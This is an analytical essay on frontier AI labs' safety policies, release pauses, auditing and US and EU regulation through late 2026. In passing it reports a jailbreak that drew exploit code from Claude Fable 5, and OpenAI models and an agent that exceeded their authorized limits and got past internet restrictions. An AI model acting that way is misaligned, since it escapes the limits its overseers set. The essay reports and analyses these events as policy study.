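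Eight days before that release, Anthropic also excluded theft by employees with access to the systems that hold the weights from what its ASL-3 security had to prevent. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. That reasoning is sensible if a thief keeps the weights private, but an employee who published them would give everyone an unguarded model.

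On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The next month it announced that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed that threshold. The list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026 says the revised threshold more closely matches the threat that concerned the company. The timing looks bad, but a company also studies its thresholds most closely when it is about to apply them. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing Mythos 5's results under both wordings.

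Other revisions made the policy stricter. In early April, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in situations where it had made no promise, though it described the change as mostly a clarification. Later that month, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

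### Exceptions at other developers

At the end of 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve published frameworks included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all been "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping earlier pledges of this kind.

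OpenAI introduced its exception for risky releases by rivals, mentioned earlier, in April 2025. The company says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that some of its safeguards would be much less valuable if other developers didn't use them, and that its own adoption might depend on theirs.

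Meta builds its exception into its danger thresholds, which depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, in the wording that METR quotes. If a rival's model already gives attackers the same help, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables that scenario.

Suppose a fifth developer releases a model with strong virology skills and few safeguards. Each of these four companies could then consider relaxing its own safeguards, arguing with some justification that attackers already have an alternative. But not every attacker would switch to the fifth developer's model, so weaker safeguards at the other four would still add to the danger. The exceptions would do less damage if they required the four companies to restore their safeguards once the fifth had improved its own.

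These clauses are good evidence that developers expect competition to affect their safeguards, because the developers wrote that expectation down, but they are much weaker evidence that competition has already affected them. A developer may also write an exception for circumstances it considers unlikely, to avoid breaking its own policy if they occur.

### Less time for testing

Complaints about rushed safety tests began before most of these clauses were written. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers of OpenAI's new models had days for work that used to take months. GPT-4's testers had been given six months, and one of them recalled that they found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests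 more efficient.

Suppose that testers take 60 days on average to find a certain dangerous ability and are equally likely to find it on any day they are still searching. They would have a 95% chance of finding it within 180 days but only an 11% chance within a week. If automation made each day's work ten times as productive, they would have a 69% chance within a week. The 60-day average and the tenfold gain are invented figures. OpenAI's answer may therefore be partly right, but to judge it, outsiders would need to know how much the automated tests find.

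Developers have also released models before publishing the results of their tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short report about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI published its report on Grok 4 about six weeks after the model's release.

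Competition plausibly caused the short tests, and the Financial Times' sources cited it as a reason. The late reports are harder to explain, because a company gains little by delaying a report on tests it has already finished. Either the tests were incomplete at launch, which would be serious, or the company gave the reports low priority.

In 2026, developers published long reports on some flagship models but still had little time for difficult tests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about a month after its first public warning about the model's cyber abilities. Anthropic noted in February that more powerful models are available by the time a large laboratory trial ends. Less frequent testing can be an improvement. In 2024, Anthropic changed from a full assessment every three months to one every six because the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to improve their methods.

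### Models withheld because of misuse

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, which is the clearest case of a developer showing restraint to reduce misuse. Most customers had to wait until June for a comparable public model, Claude Fable 5.

Some critics see restricted releases as marketing, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful it is. OpenAI faced this accusation in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse. It released the full version nine months later, having found no strong evidence that people were misusing the smaller ones.

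Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company has made such sacrifices only some of the time.

The marketing explanation is weaker for Mythos than for GPT-2, because the UK AI Security Institute's own tests supported the concern about misuse. Anthropic may still have welcomed the publicity, and a shortage of computing power could also have made a small launch convenient. To separate these motives, an outsider would need to know how many customers Anthropic could have served in April and how much they would have paid.

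The case also fits the theory that a lead over competitors makes it easier for a developer to be cautious. Anthropic could hold its model back for two months because few customers had a better model to switch to. A stronger test would be a case where a developer withheld a model while a rival was selling one just as good.

### Pauses over models that exceeded their limits

Most of the pauses in the second half of 2026 were responses to models that had acted beyond their instructions. The pauses may still reduce misuse by making attackers wait longer for a new model, but two weeks without training does not improve a classifier or an identity check.

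| Date in 2026 | What the developer did | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organizations | Misuse |
| August | OpenAI tightened controls on work with Astra | Both misuse and models exceeding their limits |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training | Models exceeding their limits |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Models exceeding their limits |
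| September | Meta disclosed that it had delayed a Muse model | Safety and security, without details |
| November | Anthropic stopped general releases of new frontier models | Misuse, according to one report |
| November | Anthropic postponed training its next model | Theft of the weights, and alignment |

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that the company had shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. OpenAI had paused training again that month after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access.

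Better knowledge of the risk explains these decisions well, because each followed a specific failure or test result. Publicity and politics may have contributed to the training pauses, since the break-in at Hugging Face had embarrassed OpenAI and attracted official attention. Those pressures explain the shelving of GPT-6.1 less well, because the public learned about it from a newspaper. The restraint did not last long, though, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December.

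Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the delay of Muse while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down. Outsiders don't know what Meta found or how long it waited, so they can't tell whether it was reacting to a danger or to an ordinary engineering problem.

### Calls to slow down and rivals' replies

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and companies jointly govern the pace of AI development, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. Anthropic adopted the proposal on evaluators unilaterally. Employees of AI companies also argued for a slower pace in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

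Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. The article notes that scientists restrained their own work on DNA in the 1970s, but that commercial rivals rarely hold back.

Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The release did not strictly contradict the essay, because Amodei had asked for a coordinated slowdown. It is also what the racing models predict.

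Anthropic then slowed down alone, to a limited extent. The delay Amodei announced on 30 November moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company would use the time partly to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following.

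Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models. This pause matters more for misuse, but the reason for it is less well documented. Scripps News describes the aim generally, as letting safety and security measures catch up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, gives the more specific condition that Anthropic must first get better at flagging misuse. If that is right, Anthropic has made what it allows itself to sell depend unusually directly on how well it monitors accounts.

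Amodei called the six-week training delay substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had been three months ahead, it would lose almost half its lead. If it had been level with a rival, it would now be up to six weeks behind. The actual setback is probably smaller, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, as UA.News notes.

OpenAI replied within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans an AI system could become, which is different from a delay. Google seems to have continued development. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also reports start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam's objection that rules for frontier developers would let companies with large legal budgets shut out newcomers.

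Amodei thinks a developer can influence its rivals by example even when agreements don't. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. He calls this a "race to the top". The history of safety frameworks gives this idea some support. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, and some developers later added classifiers for biological weapons.

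Zvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful AI, which encourages others to do the same. Amodei accepts the tension that a leading company has more influence on its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. Whether rivals follow a company's example in preventing misuse depends on the practice. A rival can copy a published classifier cheaply and without losing many sales, but it loses time if it copies a delay.

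### Share listings and computing contracts

Investors can add to the pressure from rivals. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June 2026, and Anthropic confidentially filed for its own listing the same month, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters had seen. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its customers' usage, and therefore its revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". It also described the returns on its safety spending as unclear. In one sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety work.

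Anthropic was candid about the dangers in its public filing of 26 October. The section on risks ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned that attackers might get around its safeguards or staff might switch them off by accident. The company also acknowledged that it checks customers differently depending on how they reach its models. Such disclosures inform investors of weaknesses and may protect the company from their lawsuits, but they don't oblige anyone to fix the weaknesses.

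Long-term contracts for computing power may matter more than the shareholders. Anthropic has committed to spending about $518 billion on cloud services, computing and infrastructure, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*. In 2025, its revenue was about $4.6 billion and its operating loss about $8 billion. An opinion article in Common Dreams says the commitments cover about ten years and that Anthropic can't cancel about 80% of them. It argues that such contracts and quarterly targets together create a strong incentive against any pause.

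If Anthropic paid the fixed part evenly over ten years, it would owe about $4.8 billion every six weeks. Most of that money would not be wasted during a delay in training, because the same computers can serve customers and run safety research. However, Anthropic's costs are largely fixed and its revenue depends on use, so a long pause that lost it customers could leave it short of cash.

Competitive pressure affects release dates more than refusals. The 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's newest classifiers is equivalent to losing a little over four hours of business a year. This estimate excludes customers who leave because of a refusal, and there may be many of them in cybersecurity. For most products, though, a developer loses much less business from a strict classifier than from a late launch.

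Anthropic listed on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and its shares rose by 15.9% on the day later that month when Amodei announced the training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors may have thought that caution would protect the business. They may also have been reacting to rumours, which Nolan reports had spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and one day's trading isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

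### How to tell the causes apart

The November decisions have the most competing explanations. Nolan reports that several safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the months before. A coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its offices on the day of the listing. Anthropic therefore had reason to want good publicity. But if it had mainly wanted to raise money, it would have done better to announce the delay before selling its shares, not eleven days later.

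Each explanation for a change in safeguards leads one to expect something different.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Competition | The developer loosens a safeguard soon after a rival's release, and restores it when the rival becomes stricter |
| Better knowledge of the risk | The developer publishes new evidence first, and the decision would make sense for a company with no rivals |
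| Cost | The developer keeps cheap safeguards and drops expensive ones, whatever its rivals do |
| Politics | The change follows an election or a shift in official policy, in companies with different competitive positions |
| Publicity | The developer announces its restraint widely but gives up little, and shows less restraint in private |

Dates alone won't be enough to tell whether competition led to a company's decision, because a rival's release, a new test result and a political announcement can fall in the same month. Minutes of the meetings where the company made the decision would help most, and evaluators with the same access as employees might be able to read them.

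Anthropic has said that it will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. It has set itself a deadline of 15 January for a policy proposal on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If Google or OpenAI has taken a clear lead by January and Anthropic still waits, competitive pressure will have been weaker than Anthropic assumes in its policy. If Anthropic resumes training on schedule, outsiders will need to see what it has fixed to tell whether it finished the safety work or resumed because of competitive pressure.

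## Laws, auditors and government orders

A developer loses fewer customers by adopting strict safeguards when its rivals have to adopt them too. Outside rules could make this happen, but by December 2026 the US Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models. California, New York and Illinois had passed their own laws, the European Union had one in force, and the White House had a voluntary agreement with six companies. The state laws mainly require a developer to publish a safety policy and follow it. Rules less often require the safeguards themselves to be good enough.

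### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they set capability thresholds, choose safeguards and protect unreleased weights. They must also follow the framework and publish a summary of their risk tests when they release a new model.

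SB 53 sets no minimum strength for any safeguard. A developer would break the law by dropping identity checks for users of its strongest cyber model only if its framework promised them, so companies have a reason to promise little. They can also change a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would therefore not have prevented a change like Anthropic's in February 2026, when the company dropped its general commitment to pause.

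The framework needs to cover only catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an operation like GTG-1002, in which hackers approved the main steps, might fall outside the definition no matter how much damage it did.

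The definition excludes information that people could find in similar form elsewhere, but other general-purpose AI models don't count as "elsewhere". A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by arguing that a rival's model gives the same one. Several developers' exceptions for competition are based on that argument.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a thief copied a frontier model and stripped out its refusals, the developer would not have to tell the state until someone was hurt. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger a mandatory report either.

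California's attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaches of the law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million while considering the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion averages about $1 million every two hours.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends California's general approach. Companies know the technology best, so the state lets them design their own practices and tries to verify their claims. The resulting evidence can inform later laws. The report also concludes that California needs better outside evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's approach.

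### European duties and a voluntary accord

The EU's AI Act goes further than SB 53. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duties also apply to open-weight models on the European market. For a company with revenue of $4.6 billion, the maximum fine would be about $138 million.

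A developer can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that it complies with the AI Act. The code leaves a good deal to judgement. For example, it calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what this means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as largely voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

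| Constraint | Controls it touches | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safeguards the developer has promised, security of weights, incident reports | State emergency office receives reports; attorney general enforces | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, with incident reports due in 72 hours | State office; attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
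| EU AI Act | Safeguards against systemic risk, security of weights, incident reports | European Commission | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal of the model |
| White House accord | Internal controls and audits | Internal and external auditors | No legal penalty |

SB 53 doesn't require developers to verify customers' identities before they use a model, and the EU's duties and the White House accord include no general know-your-customer (KYC) rule. China's rules on synthetic media have required providers to verify users' real identities since 2023, but the purpose is to trace who made the content, not to decide who should get a dangerous capability. American developers that check their customers usually do so by choice, although SB 53 makes the checks binding if the developer commits to them in its framework.

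### Protection for employees who report problems

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to a manager who can investigate. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

This protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. In the earlier example of a drug company exempted from a biology classifier, the analyst monitoring the account would probably qualify, but the salesman who knew about the foreign contractor probably would not. California's general whistleblower law might still protect the salesman if he reported that the developer had broken a promise in its framework.

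Contractors lost their protection as the bill went through the legislature. This is a serious gap because contractors often have access to restricted models. The outsiders who got into Mythos Preview used a contractor's credentials, and another employee of that contractor might have been the first to notice the intrusion.

A Utah bill with duties like California's would have let whistleblowers sue. The White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate majority leader, and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

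### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who live in the United States or work for Anthropic. Breaking such an order can bring criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*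 reports that a source told Fortune the company had 90 minutes to do this.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get from other models. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. The company also says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable's safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

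Anthropic had offered the older Mythos Preview to about 200 organizations. Some of them, including the security companies Dragos and Cisco, kept their access, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. Constantin attributes the difference to the export rule, not to how much each organization deserved or needed the model.

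The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5, including for its international partners.

By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes this single classifier as the fix that ended an 18-day standoff. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable harder to use for defence.

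Anthropic also promised to let the government test important models and their safeguards before release, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. Fortune (2026) described this as an attempt to avoid another delay. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common way to score jailbreaks. The score would depend on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score low on added ability.

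### What the order shows about states as controllers of access

A government can cut off a model within hours, much faster than California's attorney general could win a penalty. That speed would be valuable if a model turned out to be dangerous. But a user's nationality is a poor guide to their intent. As written, the order barred a European hospital's security team from using Fable but allowed American criminals to use it. In practice both lost access, because Anthropic couldn't distinguish users by nationality.

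A government that wants to restrict access precisely therefore depends on the developer's identity checks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that an order restricting access can also apply to companies that build a restricted model into their own tools, because a foreign employee's indirect use may count as an export. Those companies would need to know the nationality of everyone whose requests reach the model. This amounts to a know-your-customer rule for one company's models, based on users' citizenship rather than what they intend to do.

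The order also gave Anthropic no clear standard to meet. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a fair and transparent process set out in law. Its complaint is reasonable, because every developer's models have some jailbreaks, and a company can't prepare for a ban without knowing which jailbreaks will trigger one.

US allies also have to worry that a decision made in Washington could cut them off from defensive tools, as happened to ENISA. European governments could respond by relying more on open-weight models, which neither a developer nor a foreign government can switch off. If many countries did that, orders like this one would control less of the access that matters.

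### What an auditor has to see

Governments and the public still depend heavily on what developers report about themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to verify developers' claims, much as financial auditors examine a company's accounts. The audits would cover the whole company, because a model can do harm before its release and bad decisions can undermine good technology.

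The drug company's exemption shows why access matters, since an auditor with an ordinary account would find the biology classifier working and miss the exemption. Suppose 52 of the developer's 10,000 business accounts are exempt, and the developer lets the auditor test accounts at random. A sample of 100 would have about a 41% chance of including an exempt account, and the auditor would have to test about 560 for a 95% chance. A complete list of exemptions would let the auditor examine all 52 immediately, but the developer's list might be incomplete, so a careful auditor would also test a random sample.

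To judge trusted access, an auditor would need the files on approved and rejected applicants and a record of everyone who can reach each model, including suppliers' staff. The auditor could use monitoring logs to see whether alerts led to action. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors read governance records and interview staff to assess safety culture. An auditor could then look for objections to past releases and check whether any changed a decision.

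An audit can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes its systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore want automated checks of settings that change often, new reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and periodic assessments of matters that change more slowly, such as culture.

They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

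| Level | What the audit can support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Best current practice; recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | A broader view of the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Greater confidence, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
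| AAL-4 | Confidence that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Even a good audit in 2026 could therefore miss something that a developer had deliberately hidden.

Goyal and colleagues tested how much access an auditor needs. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internal activity the auditors could see, how many queries they could make and how much computing power they had. Seeing the internal activity was decisive when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported a model's real response or substituted its response to a different input. More queries and computing power helped more than seeing the internal activity when the auditor had to measure whether a model treated two groups differently.

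The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Seeing one layer of internal activity gave the auditor most of the benefit, and seeing more did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lies. A developer that refuses to reveal everything inside a model could therefore sometimes offer more queries or computing power instead. But the first two tasks used small models that the researchers had built, and none of the three involved customer files or staff interviews, which matter more for judging access controls.

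Outside evaluators usually get much less access than these proposals would give them. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Goyal and colleagues note that three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face break-in. The researchers could investigate only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

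Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access that could fit the EU code's wording. At the lowest level, evaluators can only question the model and read its answers. At the middle level, they can also see some of its internal activity and get substantial information about how it works. At the highest level, they can see everything and retrain the model, which would let them find out what someone who stole it could do with it.

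### Who pays and who may read the report

An auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please that developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, so that companies can't choose an auditor for its leniency. They also recommend a waiting period for people moving between auditing and the AI industry, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

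Anthropic's draft federal bill, described below, would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators could still feel pressure to write favorable reports so that they are hired again. Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor earns $2 million per audit and expects ten more from the same client. A harsh report wouldn't reduce the fee for that audit, but it could cost the auditor $20 million in future work. A regulator could remove this pressure by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on all developers.

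Brundage and colleagues also want a body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Two California bills introduced in 2025 had related aims. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 proposed that the state license private organizations to certify models, and its original version offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits. This protection would encourage developers to seek certification, but it could leave victims uncompensated if the certifier made a mistake.

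People also disagree about how much the public should see. SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, their own security, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions where they can and keep the full text for five years. Developers also send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses behind closed doors as well as public releases.

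Brundage and colleagues would let auditors and companies publish a summary or redacted report, with the full version going to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Some secrecy is sensible, because a list of prompts that defeat a classifier would help attackers. But OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the outside report on the Hugging Face break-in, which gave it too much control over an account of its own failure. An independent auditor could decide what to redact instead. Developers could also publish the number of exempt accounts, or the time they take to ban an attacker, without helping anyone get past a safeguard.

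### Federal proposals in December 2026

The most developed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill would require published safety plans, incident reports and reviews by independent verification organizations. The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, says it would hold developers and their verifiers to the same standard of adequately mitigating catastrophic risk. Under that standard, developers would need adequate safeguards as well as a published policy.

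The bill grew out of a longer draft from June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have given licensed auditors full access to company records, staff and systems every six months. Developers that failed to comply could have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and protect whistleblowers. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review the developers regularly and report any imminent danger within 72 hours.

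Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of what SB 53 calls catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The jailbreak behind the June order would fall far short of this standard, if Anthropic's account of it is right. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that Anthropic wrote the bill and would be regulated by it.

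The Senate draft centres on a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Senators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof of those steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). The draft would also give federal courts a role, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

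A duty of care could also clarify when a developer is liable for misuse. In an ordinary negligence case, a victim generally has to show that the developer owed a duty of care and that its carelessness helped cause the harm, though the developer can argue that the attacker was responsible. A duty that only the commerce secretary could enforce wouldn't necessarily let victims sue.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed much stricter rules. Their bill would require companies to get government authorization before developing or distributing certain advanced models, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison.

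None of these proposals was close to becoming law in early December. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump still opposes much regulation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Ted Cruz, a Republican negotiator in the Senate, hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

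### Whether rules would help careful developers

A rule that binds every developer can remove the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. After the June order, Anthropic called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

To deter violations, the expected penalty has to exceed what the violator gains. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer saves $50 million by weakening a safeguard and has a 20% chance of getting caught. The fine would have to exceed $250 million to make the saving unprofitable on average. California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation is far below that. The penalties in the June draft could reach $250 million after 250 days, so their effect would depend on how long a breach lasted. Bad publicity and the threat of losing access to a market could also deter developers.

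Critics worry that complex rules favour large companies. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that inconsistent state laws cost smaller businesses the most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If compliance cost every developer $10 million a year, it would take 2% of revenue from a company earning $500 million and 0.05% from one earning $20 billion.

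Most of the US proposals and state laws reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers from the heaviest duties, but attackers can use a small company's model if it is capable enough. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future. A threshold based on dangerous capability would cover more of these models than one based on revenue, but a small company would then have to pay for tests to find out whether the law applied to it.

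Federal rules could also keep weak standards in place if they override stronger state laws. The June draft would have put a three-year block on state laws about how companies build models, a period the Utah lawmaker Doug Fiefia called "a lifetime in AI". The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

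Trahan's revision of 19 November would instead make the federal rules a minimum, leaving more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This seems better for preventing misuse, because a state could respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress. Companies would get less of the uniformity they want, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. For example, a state law requiring developers to identify every user might protect the public better against attackers but protect users' privacy less.
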